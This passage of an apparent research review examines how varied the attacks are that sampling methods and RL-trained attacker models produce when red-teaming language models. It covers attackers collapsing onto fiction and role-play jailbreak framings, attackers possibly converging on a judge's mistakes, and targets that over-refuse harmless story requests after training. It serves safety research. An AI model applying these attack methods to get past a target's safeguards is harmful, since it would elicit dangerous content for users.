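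The researchers say that PDPS covers a broader range of failure modes, but their evidence only shows that the texts are more varied. Among the unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the mean embedding distance ranged from 0.36 to 0.55 on the four benchmarks with PDPS, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 with ordinary sampling. Some of that gain is expected because PDPS selects for differences in meaning, although the wording also became more varied. The researchers didn't sort the answers by cause, so they found more instances of a known kind of failure, in more varied forms, but didn't establish that any were new kinds.

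### Avoiding duplicates and choosing from a pool

Ordinary sampling wastes computation on texts it has already produced. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distinct Leaf Enumeration, which avoids this by treating all the texts that survive a cutoff as branches of a tree. The method first generates the greedy answer and records every point where another token also survived the cutoff. It then goes back to the most probable unexplored branch, completes it greedily and repeats. With a small Qwen model and a min-p cutoff, eight attempts solved 53% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 46% for ordinary sampling.

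These answers are all worded differently, but they can still mean the same thing. The method stops a branch early when its wording merges with that of an earlier one, and more than 85% of the branches it stopped would have ended in the same final answer. It also searches only the tree left after the cutoff, so it can't find anything the cutoff has removed. Because it explores the most probable branches first, it is likely to reach a very rare failure late, if at all.

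Another approach is to draw many samples and keep a small, varied subset. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes a method called PoolDPP, which turns each text *y* in the pool into an embedding of length 1 and gives it a quality score *κ(y)* based on its probability. The chance of choosing a set *S* of a given size is

$$P(S) \propto \Big(\prod_{y\in S}\kappa(y)\Big)\det\big(\Phi_S^\top\Phi_S\big)$$

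where the columns of Φ_S are the embeddings of the chosen texts. The determinant is the squared volume that those embeddings span, so it is small when two texts are close in meaning. For two texts it equals one minus the square of their cosine similarity. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 scores about 0.10 and a pair with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.96, so with equal quality the second pair is almost ten times as likely to be the one chosen.

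The quality score has its own temperature, which acts on the probability of a whole text instead of on each token. Raising it gives quality less weight and variety more. This can't introduce nonsense or useful text that isn't already in the pool.

This limit was clear in a test where a model had to turn ambiguous questions, each with up to three valid readings, into database queries. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings, and PoolDPP's sets of three queries recovered 52% to 53% of those. At least 58% of the valid readings were therefore missing before selection began, while selection lost only about another 20%.

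On school maths problems, the method made sets of ten solutions much more varied but no more likely to include a right answer. At its most varied setting, 91.5% of the sets included one, compared with 92.5% for the best ordinary sampling, and the share of individual solutions that were right fell from 68% to 50%. For red teaming, selection mainly reduces how much a reviewer has to read. If 9,000 of 10,000 failing outputs show the same failure mode, a spread-out subset could help the reviewer notice the other failure modes sooner, provided the embeddings separate them.

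### Asking for a list

All the methods so far use the probabilities that follow from one prompt. Changing the prompt changes those probabilities. When a tester asks for a list, the model can avoid repeating items because the earlier ones are in its context. It can't do this across independent samples.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that ask for one answer, two answers or a list of as many as possible, repeating each prompt until it had produced 50 answers per request. On a set of real user requests, each given to a randomly chosen model, the 50 answers included 13.7 distinct ones when the prompt asked for one answer, 18.3 when it asked for two and 27.8 when it asked for a list. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and then 3.7 out of 10. Quality also fell from the start of each list to the end, and on another set of requests the listed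 answers were about a third as long as single ones. A list may therefore suit a tester who wants ideas for attacks better than one who needs long, finished test prompts.

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The prompt asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas its most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set that resembles the distribution it learned in pretraining. The researchers drew 30 answers for each of 100 poem openings, 100 story openings and 100 joke topics. The table gives the mean embedding distance, multiplied by 100 and averaged across models.

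| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Another one" at each turn of a conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Lists of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling with earlier lists in view | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of single requests, but plain lists provided 59% to 89% of that gain. Keeping earlier lists in the context added little, which is discouraging for testers who hope to get new attacks by pasting in old ones. Human raters saw more benefit from the probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with lists and 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, however, lists did nearly as well as Verbalized Sampling (2.93 against 3.01).

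The method worked after every stage of post-training and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. It can be combined with a higher temperature or min-p, and larger models gained more from it. Asking only for answers below a probability threshold increased variety further. However, the model writes these probabilities as text, so an answer labelled 0.001 wouldn't necessarily appear once in a thousand draws.

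Liu and colleagues later compared the method with a plain request to list all possible answers, using Llama 8B and GPT-4o. They asked simple questions, which have a fixed set of answers such as the days of the week, and open-ended ones. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers.

| | Simple, 50 answers, Llama | Simple, 50 answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, 200 answers, Llama | Open-ended, 200 answers, GPT-4o |
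|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 88.6% | 89.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Plain list, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Verbalized Sampling instructions, probabilities removed | 72.0% | 68.1% | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| Verbalized Sampling instructions | 79.2% | 68.6% | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The plain list scored higher than the Verbalized Sampling instructions in every column, although only slightly for Llama on open-ended requests. Asking for probabilities improved one style of prompt a little and usually made the other worse, so the rest of the wording seems to matter at least as much. This experiment differs from the earlier one because its prompts asked for every possible answer instead of five, and its score also counts quality. In both studies, a list gave far more variety than repeated single requests, and a tester could reasonably start with a plain one.

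Lists also repeat answers eventually, because the model usually writes each new list without the earlier ones in its prompt. Still, Llama's coverage on the open-ended requests rose from 16% with 100 answers to 26% with 200, so the plain list was still producing many new answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to add variety. None of these comparisons measured how many failure modes the answers exposed. Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling doesn't make models less safe, which suggests that asking a target for a varied list won't by itself bring out its rare unsafe answers.

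### When a failure has almost no probability

Suppose a generator would write the prompt that exposes some failure once in ten million draws. If the prompt is rare because of a single unlikely token, raising the temperature to 1.5 makes its probability about one in 46,000, before accounting for the probability that invalid tokens also gain. If the rest of the prompt is long and easy to spoil, a higher temperature may make it even rarer. At the original temperature, a pool of 10,000 samples has about one chance in a thousand of containing the prompt, however well the tester selects from it. Enumerating branches may mean going through a vast number of more likely texts before reaching the prompt.

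Prompting a model for something different helps by ruling out common outputs. If ten familiar kinds of attack have 99% of the probability, and the model obeys an instruction to avoid them while the relative probabilities of its other outputs stay the same, each of those other outputs becomes 100 times as likely. An output with a probability of one in ten million would then have a probability of one in 100,000, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would still take about 300,000 draws. Real models may do better or worse. Dierking and colleagues' experiments suggest that a generator trained hard towards one kind of output may not even recognise what it has been told to produce.

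A prompt that points towards the failure can do far more. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-32B gave an unsafe answer to 15% of one benchmark's requests within 64 ordinary draws. PDPS raised this to 43%, and 1,024 ordinary draws reached 56%. With a small change to the wording of the requests, 64 ordinary draws were enough to reach 99%. But the researchers already knew that this change makes unsafe answers more likely, and a tester looking for an unknown failure doesn't have that knowledge.

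## Why do models trained to find attacks repeat themselves?

A tester with access to the generator's weights can also train it to write attacks that work. Perez and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022, using reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. But a classifier that scores each exchange separately rewards effectiveness without rewarding variety, which they also wanted. The thousandth copy of a successful prompt gets the same reward as the original, so a generator can get a perfect score by repeating one prompt.

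Red-teaming papers usually call a model trained to find attacks an attacker, and attackers are well known to settle into a narrower range of attacks. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), for example, lists among the field's open problems that attack patterns converge over training and put less pressure on the target.

### What group-relative training rewards

Many recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the standard methods in the MARA comparison above. One round of training works as follows:

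1. The attacker writes several attacks on the same harmful request, for example 16 attempts to get instructions for identity theft.
2. The target answers each attack, and the judge gives it a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage relative to the group.
4. Training makes the tokens of attacks with positive advantages more likely and those of attacks with negative advantages less likely. The updated attacker then writes the next batch.

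The advantage of attack *i* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing. The attacker therefore learns nothing from requests on which its attacks always succeed or always fail.

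Now suppose that ten of the 16 attacks pose as fiction, four use role play and two use a code. Six of the fiction attacks succeed, as do one role-play attack and one code attack. Half of the attacks succeed, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The advantages add up to +2 for fiction, −2 for role play and 0 for codes. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards fiction and away from role play, even though the successful role-play attack may have exposed a weakness that no fictional story would reach.

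The usual version of GRPO also limits how much training can change the attacker. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% within one update, and a KL penalty discourages the attacker from drifting far from the base model. Neither limit depends on whether the attacks differ. The clipping limit also resets with each update, so a small preference can still grow over many rounds.

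### An attacker that writes thrillers

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues reported such narrowing in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026). Their method, AdvGRPO, trains attackers with GRPO and a more detailed reward. A judge model scores how harmful, relevant and detailed the target's answer is, and separately scores whether the attack is coherent, keeps to the original request and follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions.

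The training worked very well by the usual measure, attack success rate. Against GPT-4.1, single attacks by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 23% of held-out requests before training and 79% after. But the attacker had settled on a narrow set of framings. It nearly always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel, whether the request was for identity theft or a fake news story.

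The researchers tried two ways of keeping the attacker's next-token probabilities spread out. When entropy falls below a set level, the first method adds a bonus for entropy over the first five tokens, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether training on each token will raise or lower entropy and reweights the tokens so the effects cancel. The researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps each and drew eight attacks per test request from each.

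| | Neither fix | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO changed almost nothing. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by ten points. It was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker write incoherent text. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks written with the bonus and found documentaries, screenplays, training courses and security consultants alongside the novels. All of these put the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario, so the researchers concluded that the bonus had changed the attacks' surface details but not their strategy.

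An attacker model can give similar probabilities to "thriller", "screenplay" and "documentary" as its next word and still use the same strategy every time. The researchers suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier attacks, as some search methods already do. They also suspect that the target model did poorly on unfamiliar attacks because it was trained against such a narrow range.

The experiment has no untrained attacker for comparison, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed. The attacker's instructions may also explain some of the repetition, since the reward depended partly on following the strategy they described. The researchers didn't try training with several different sets of instructions.

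### Three runs with rising success and falling variety

Two studies from November 2026 measured the loss directly. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained the same kind of Qwen attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker's instructions described no strategies, and it was rewarded only for attacks that a single classifier labeled successful. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice with GRPO, using 16 attacks per request on 96 requests for each update. Tava then trained the target with one round of DPO on successful attacks, which taught it to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer.

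After each attacker update, Tava drew eight attacks on each of 26 other requests and computed what the paper calls attack diversity retention. For each request *b*, let $d_b(u)$ be the mean embedding distance between the attacks after update *u*. The measure divides the total over all requests by the total for the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 0.75 means the attacks on a typical request have lost a quarter of their original spread. The table gives the values for the three runs and the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded. Tava measured success against the original, untrained target to keep the figures comparable.

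| Rounds completed | Spread kept (runs 1, 2, 3) | First attack succeeded (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

By the end of all three runs, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on every request. A tester who tracked only success would have seen the attacker steadily improve, even though the spread of its attacks fell by 37% to 39%.

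Variety rose before it fell. In the first run, it reached 1.41 times its original level after one update and stayed above that original level for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 times after two updates. A tester who stopped at that point would have concluded that training makes attackers more varied. Groups with a single success may have contributed to the rise, since they supplied roughly half or more of the positive advantage in the first three updates. A lone success gets a very large advantage, so different requests may have pulled the attacker in different directions. Tava didn't test this, and the early values vary so much between runs that some of the rise could be chance.

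The mix of successful attacks also changed. Fiction and other hypothetical framing accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 65% to 16%. But the third run ended with its successes spread fairly evenly over four strategies, and its embedding distance had fallen as much as in the first run, where one strategy accounted for 79% of successes. The attacks in the third run must therefore have become more alike within strategies too, and a tester who only counted strategies would have missed much of the narrowing.

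Part of the fall comes from how it was measured. The trained attackers wrote longer attacks, up to about twice the original length, and the embeddings of long attacks were closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were higher, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. That comparison is rough because, in two of the runs, most of the trained attacks fell into the longest group, which has no upper length limit.

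Tava also stopped training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that variety was low in all three runs. Variety had rebounded before, from 0.66 to 0.83 in one run, so stopping at a low point probably makes the result look a little stronger than it is. Still, variety ended at similar levels in all three runs, well below where it started.

### Testing six explanations

Every run in that study used the same set-up, so the study couldn't show what caused the narrowing. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) added three runs of 24 attacker updates each. One repeated the original set-up, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate while still updating the target.

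| | Updated target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread kept after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread kept after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava used these runs and the records of the earlier ones to test six possible causes.

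| Possible cause | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse, so fewer attacks still work | Variety fell sooner against a frozen target | Not needed for narrowing |
| Some attacks work better regardless of training | Attacks similar to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 14 points more often | Present in every run, source unknown |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were more alike than all attacks in 72 of 72 earlier updates | Fits the records, no direct test |
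| Each update uses a random 512 attacks at most | The chosen attacks were as varied as the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates do the damage | The run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still narrowed | Not the main cause |
| The measure reacts to something else | Adjusting for length raised the final values by 0.05 to 0.14 | A partial explanation |

After 12 updates, the attacker with a frozen target had lost half of its spread, while the one with an updated target had lost only 11%. This is the most surprising result, because a target that keeps patching its weaknesses might be expected to leave the attacker with fewer options. After 24 updates, the difference had nearly disappeared. Updating the target seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates without preventing it.

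The gap of 0.395 probably overstates the delay. The three runs of the first study used the same set-up as the run with an updated target, and they had kept 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 of their spread by that point, so 0.891 was unusually high. The average of all four is 0.76, which gives a gap of about 0.27. The frozen run also began with two very large updates. Freezing the target can't have caused them, because the set-ups were identical until the other run's target was first updated, which happened after the attacker's second update. Chance may therefore have made the frozen run narrow earlier.

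Halving the learning rate mostly meant that the attacker had learned less by a given update. After 12 updates, that run had kept practically all its variety, but only 16% of its attacks worked. When between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, the average spread was 0.75 in that run, compared with 0.68 with a frozen target and 0.93 with an updated one.

### How a small advantage takes over

Tava's records suggest how the remaining two causes could work together. For each update, Tava identified the most common four-word opening among the attacks. With an updated target, that opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% in the last four updates. In the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded only somewhat more often than the others (62% versus 52%).

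A ten-point gap in success rate is enough because GRPO compares each attack's reward with the group average. If 85% of attacks share an opening that works 62% of the time, and the rest work 52% of the time, the average reward is about 0.605. This gives the common opening an average advantage of about +0.03 and the others about −0.17. Tava recorded similar values, with the common opening near zero from update 17 on and the others between −0.12 and −0.18 over the next few updates. GRPO was discouraging attacks that still worked about half the time because they worked slightly less often than the common opening.

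This account is plausible but not proved. Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely, or test whether changing the reward would bring back variety. In the three earlier runs, a strategy's share of successes barely predicted whether the attacker used it more in the next update (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01).

It is also unclear why some attacks have an advantage. The target may be weaker against them, but the judge may also be more likely to count answers to them as harmful. In that case, the attacker would be converging partly on the judge's mistakes. Tava used one judge and one encoder, and no person checked the labels. Each set-up in the second study was run only once, and each target update lasted only about 12 training steps. A target that learned faster might have produced a different result.

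Neither study counted failure modes, and a narrower attacker doesn't necessarily find fewer of them. The untrained attacker succeeded in 4.3% of 208 attacks, or about nine times. After training against an updated target, it succeeded about 174 times, and those successes could easily include more failure modes than the original nine. In a longer search, however, once the trained attacker has found the failure modes its usual framing can expose, most of its further successes will be repeats, and the untrained attacker may eventually find more failure modes.

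### The case for self-play

In self-play, one model writes attacks, answers them, and learns from the results of both. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this keeps attacks varied. When the model finds an attack that works, it learns to resist it, so the attack stops earning rewards and the model has to look for another.

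Self-RedTeam gives the model a seed prompt, which may be harmful or harmless. In the attacking role, the model reasons privately and rewrites the prompt. In the defending role, it answers the new prompt without seeing that reasoning. A judge scores the exchange, and one role's gain on safety is the other's loss. The attacking role can also win by getting the defending role to refuse a harmless request, which stops the model from learning to refuse everything.

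Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured with sentence embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. The difference was larger when GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed target, which the researchers describe as similar to the approach of Perez and colleagues, used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Self-RedTeam did not use any single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. The effective number of tactics was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the other attacker.

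When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, it produced the least varied attacks of the methods they compared. Some of the benefit of self-play therefore depends on letting the model plan an attack before writing it, not only on having it play both roles.

### The case against shared weights

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that using the same weights for attacker and defender mixes up their objectives and biases the search for attacks, making them less diverse and less difficult. The model may even refuse to write attacks, since it is also learning to refuse harmful requests. The paper adds that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as the defender. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. These concerns are reasonable, but the paper presents them as reasons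 for its design rather than as measurements of variety.

A group led from King's College London made the argument mathematical in May 2026. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, write the combined update for a model with weights *θ* as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A, y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

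Here $y_A$ is the attack, $y_D$ is the answer, and *r* is positive for a safe, useful answer and negative for an unsafe one. After a safe answer, the update makes that answer more likely and the attack less likely. After an unsafe answer, it does the reverse. Both changes act on the same weights, so changing how the model attacks also changes how it defends.

Suppose the model takes a small training step of size *η* for the defending role only. The attacking role's expected reward then changes by about *η* times the inner product of the two roles' gradients. If the gradients point in opposite directions, improving the defence makes the attacks worse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles end up consistent with each other, so the attacks no longer seriously test the defence.

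Liu and colleagues prove that the defending role answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can gain by changing its strategy alone. But a model that refuses everything can also be at an equilibrium. So even if training works as intended and reaches one, that doesn't guarantee a useful model or varied attacks.

To remedy this, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the shared model and train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role. Their attackers' success rate was about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when the two methods played against each other, and about 15% higher against the same base model. This suggests that separate weights make attackers stronger, but stronger attackers aren't necessarily more varied, as Tava's runs show.

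The conflict between the roles may also be weak. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured it in a Qwen model over 500 episodes and found an average cosine similarity of −0.008 between the gradients of the attacking and defending roles. A value of −1 would mean that the updates cancel completely, and 0 that they are unrelated. The 95% interval runs from −0.010 to −0.007, so the conflict is statistically clear but very small. It could still build up over thousands of steps, but this result is weak support for the idea that the roles constantly undo each other's learning.

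### Real conflicts and different baselines

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing attackers with different things.

| Study | Weights of the two roles | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Shared | Attacker trained against a fixed target | 17.8% more variety |
| Tava, first study | Separate | Same attacker before training | 37% to 39% less variety |
| Tava, second study | Separate | Attacker trained against a frozen target | More variety after 12 updates, about the same after 24 |

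Self-RedTeam's 17.8% gain in variety is compatible with the losses in Tava's first study. Suppose training against a fixed target cuts an attacker's variety from 100 to 50. A self-play attacker that keeps 59 would be about 18% more varied than the one trained against a fixed target, but still 41% less varied than before training. The gain therefore shows only that self-play loses less variety than training against a fixed target, not that it preserves the original variety.

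The studies disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Liu and colleagues report that attacks stayed varied throughout training with self-play but kept getting less varied with a fixed target. In Tava's second study, updating the target helped for a while, but the two attackers ended up with about equally narrow ranges of attacks.

OpenAI's experience is closer to Tava's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker at very large scale. It also calls its method self-play, although the attacker and its targets are separate models. Attackers trained alone were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. But attackers trained together with a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks too. Wallace and colleagues found that using many targets with different weaknesses helped, because no single attack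 worked best on all of them.

Their evidence on variety is mostly descriptive. In one test with nine frozen targets, attacks that worked on one target often failed on others. They take this as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies, but small changes to one strategy, each fitted to a particular model, could produce the same pattern.

Several design differences could explain why self-play did better for Liu and colleagues. Their model reasoned privately before attacking, which clearly mattered, and they rewarded it for keeping the intent of each seed prompt. It also trained on 26,000 different prompts, whereas Tava's attacker saw the same 96 requests in every update. Tava compared attacks on the same request, while the published map of Self-RedTeam's attacks covers 1,000 different seed prompts. An attacker can repeat itself on each request and still look varied across many,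 as with the summaries Kirk and colleagues studied.

None of these variety figures resolves the separate objection to shared weights. Liu and colleagues changed whether the target could learn, and Tava used separate weights in every run. A direct test would train two attackers with the same prompts, rewards and private reasoning, one sharing weights with its target and one not, and then count the kinds of failure each one finds.

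## What does a narrow sampler do to adversarial training and preference data?

Developers usually look for failures so they can train the target not to repeat them. In adversarial training, an attacker finds prompts that make the target fail, the developer trains the target to handle those prompts safely, and the attacker tries again. If the attacker keeps returning to one kind of attack, as in Tava's runs, the developer trains the target mostly on that kind.

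Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 attacks of three kinds, and the developer trains the target on every attack that works.

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Training examples | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 850 | 510 | 60% | 5% |
| Role play | 140 | 84 | 60% | 20% |
| A rare language | 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |

The attack success rate falls from 60% to about 8%. But anyone who writes in the rare language still succeeds 60% of the time, and a tester who used the three kinds equally often would measure a 28% success rate. Further rounds may not help much, because an attacker trained with GRPO learns nothing from a request on which all its attempts fail.

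*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers against targets they had not trained with. It compared the DACE method with MAGIC, an earlier method that also alternates between training an attacker and a separate target. The table gives the share of 600 harmful requests on which each attacker succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attacker | Against MAGIC's target | Against DACE's target | Against four other models (average) |
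|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% | 10.3% | 33.5% |
| MAGIC's, after 300 steps | 3.8% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| DACE's, after 300 steps | 16.3% | 5.3% | 67.7% |

A developer who tested MAGIC's target only with MAGIC's attacker would measure a failure rate of 3.8%, but an untrained attacker succeeds almost three times as often. MAGIC's attacker also got worse, succeeding against the four other models on 43.9% of requests after 150 steps but only 14.3% after 300. Some of the fall in its measured success against MAGIC's target therefore came from the attacker getting weaker rather than the target getting safer. DACE's target has a milder version of the same problem, since the untrained attacker succeeds against it about twice as often as the attacker it trained with does.

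### The AdvGRPO target on unfamiliar attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attacker nearly always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen target model against attackers of two sizes and tested its resistance to attack on four public benchmarks. One of these, DAN, consists of jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online. The table gives attack success rates and includes two rival methods discussed earlier, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame.

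| Target | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

With the larger attacker, training removed 93% of the successful attacks on WildGuardTest and about 75% on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but only 39% on DAN. The researchers suspect the attacker's narrow range caused the smaller reduction on DAN. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off because they thought further training might only fit the target more closely to that range.

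The paper did not test this explanation by training a second target against a more varied attacker. The strength of the attacks also matters. When the attacker started untrained, average success on DAN over three runs was 29.4%, compared with 22.9% for the full method, although each average had a standard deviation of about 6 points.

A varied attacker doesn't help much if the target learns little from its attacks. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that self-play made Self-RedTeam's attacks 4% more varied than the untrained model's, so its attacker had not narrowed by that measure. Its target still did worse than AdvGRPO's on all four benchmarks.

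### Training on a wider range of attacks

DACE rewards its attacker for variety directly. Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, with the styles taken from an earlier search method called Rainbow Teaming. The attacker states which of the 120 cells each attack belongs to. Its extra reward depends on how much the attack would even out the archive of successful attacks:

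$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(\text{archive} + x) - H(\text{archive})}{\max_b\,[H(\text{archive} + b) - H(\text{archive})]}\right)$$

*H* is the entropy of the archive's distribution over cells, and the denominator is the largest gain any single cell *b* could give. An attack in the emptiest cell gets a reward of 1, and one in an overcrowded cell gets 0. Without the denominator, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because one more attack changes a large archive very little. Failed attacks get half the reward.

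An attacker could cheat by naming a rare cell but writing a familiar attack. Near the end of training, the researchers used a separate classifier to check 4,000 attacks, and its label matched the stated cell 95% of the time.

DACE also keeps retesting old attacks, because training on new attacks can make a target vulnerable to old ones again. If an archived attack has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, DACE estimates its chance of working as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). A new attack enters the archive with one success, so its estimate is 0.67. One refusal lowers this to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.4, below the cutoff of 0.45, so DACE drops the attack. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, which makes old results count for less and brings uncertain attacks back for testing.

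Yu and colleagues then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Grid cells filled by the end | Success on WildJailbreak | Success of attacks from around step 100 on the finished target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| No reward for variety | 35% | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| No retesting of old attacks | 99% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Without the reward for variety, the attacker filled about a third of the grid, and twice as many unfamiliar attacks succeeded. Without retesting, the attacks were just as varied, but nearly a quarter of the early ones worked on the finished target. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid of strategies without the reward had almost no effect (19.8% to 19.3%).

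This is the most direct evidence that variety in training attacks improves robustness, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Each reduced version was run only once, but the full method's results ranged from 6.2% to 7.6% over three runs, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A bigger concern is that the judge used for these figures also supplied the training reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, success on WildJailbreak was nearly the same for DACE (25.7%) and MAGIC (26.2%). With a third judge, WildGuard, it was 25.7% for DACE and 46.7% for MAGIC.

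DACE's lead over MAGIC was more consistent against automated attackers that weren't used in its training. With GPT-4o as the judge, DACE beat MAGIC against all six attackers on each of three target models, by averages of 4 to 11 points. But the grid only describes attacks that fit in one message. When attackers spread a request over several turns, they succeeded on 79.1% of requests against the target trained with DACE, compared with 85.4% against the one trained with MAGIC and 94.9% before training.

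In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained two targets that differed only in the source of their training attacks. The first source was a reinforcement-learning attacker that had seen no jailbreak templates, and the second was PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each refusal. They tested both targets against PAIR and four other attack methods, and scored each answer for how convincing and specific its harmful content was. Across the five methods, the average harm score fell by 43.2% for the first target and 28.6% for the second. The target trained on PAIR attacks improved a lot against PAIR but much less against methods that work differently.

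The researchers take this as evidence for broader attack data. But their learned attacker had converged on fictional framings, which also dominate the jailbreaks people use. Its attacks may have transferred well because they resembled those common jailbreaks, rather than because they were varied.

This concentration also made the target refuse more harmless requests, since a model that sees harmful requests mostly inside stories can learn to refuse stories in general. The target complied with only 8% of harmless requests set in games or stories, and with 44.4% of all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals. Yu and colleagues measured 90.8% compliance on XSTest for the same model before any such training.

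Image research suggests the same thing. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors on two kinds of attack, tested them on a third, and concluded that broader training helps against unseen attacks.

### Defences that carry over to new attacks

Developers may not need to sample every kind of attack if the target model learns to recognise what attacks have in common. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives the strongest evidence for this. Its method learns which attention heads (the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens) to strengthen or weaken so that the model rejects harmful requests.

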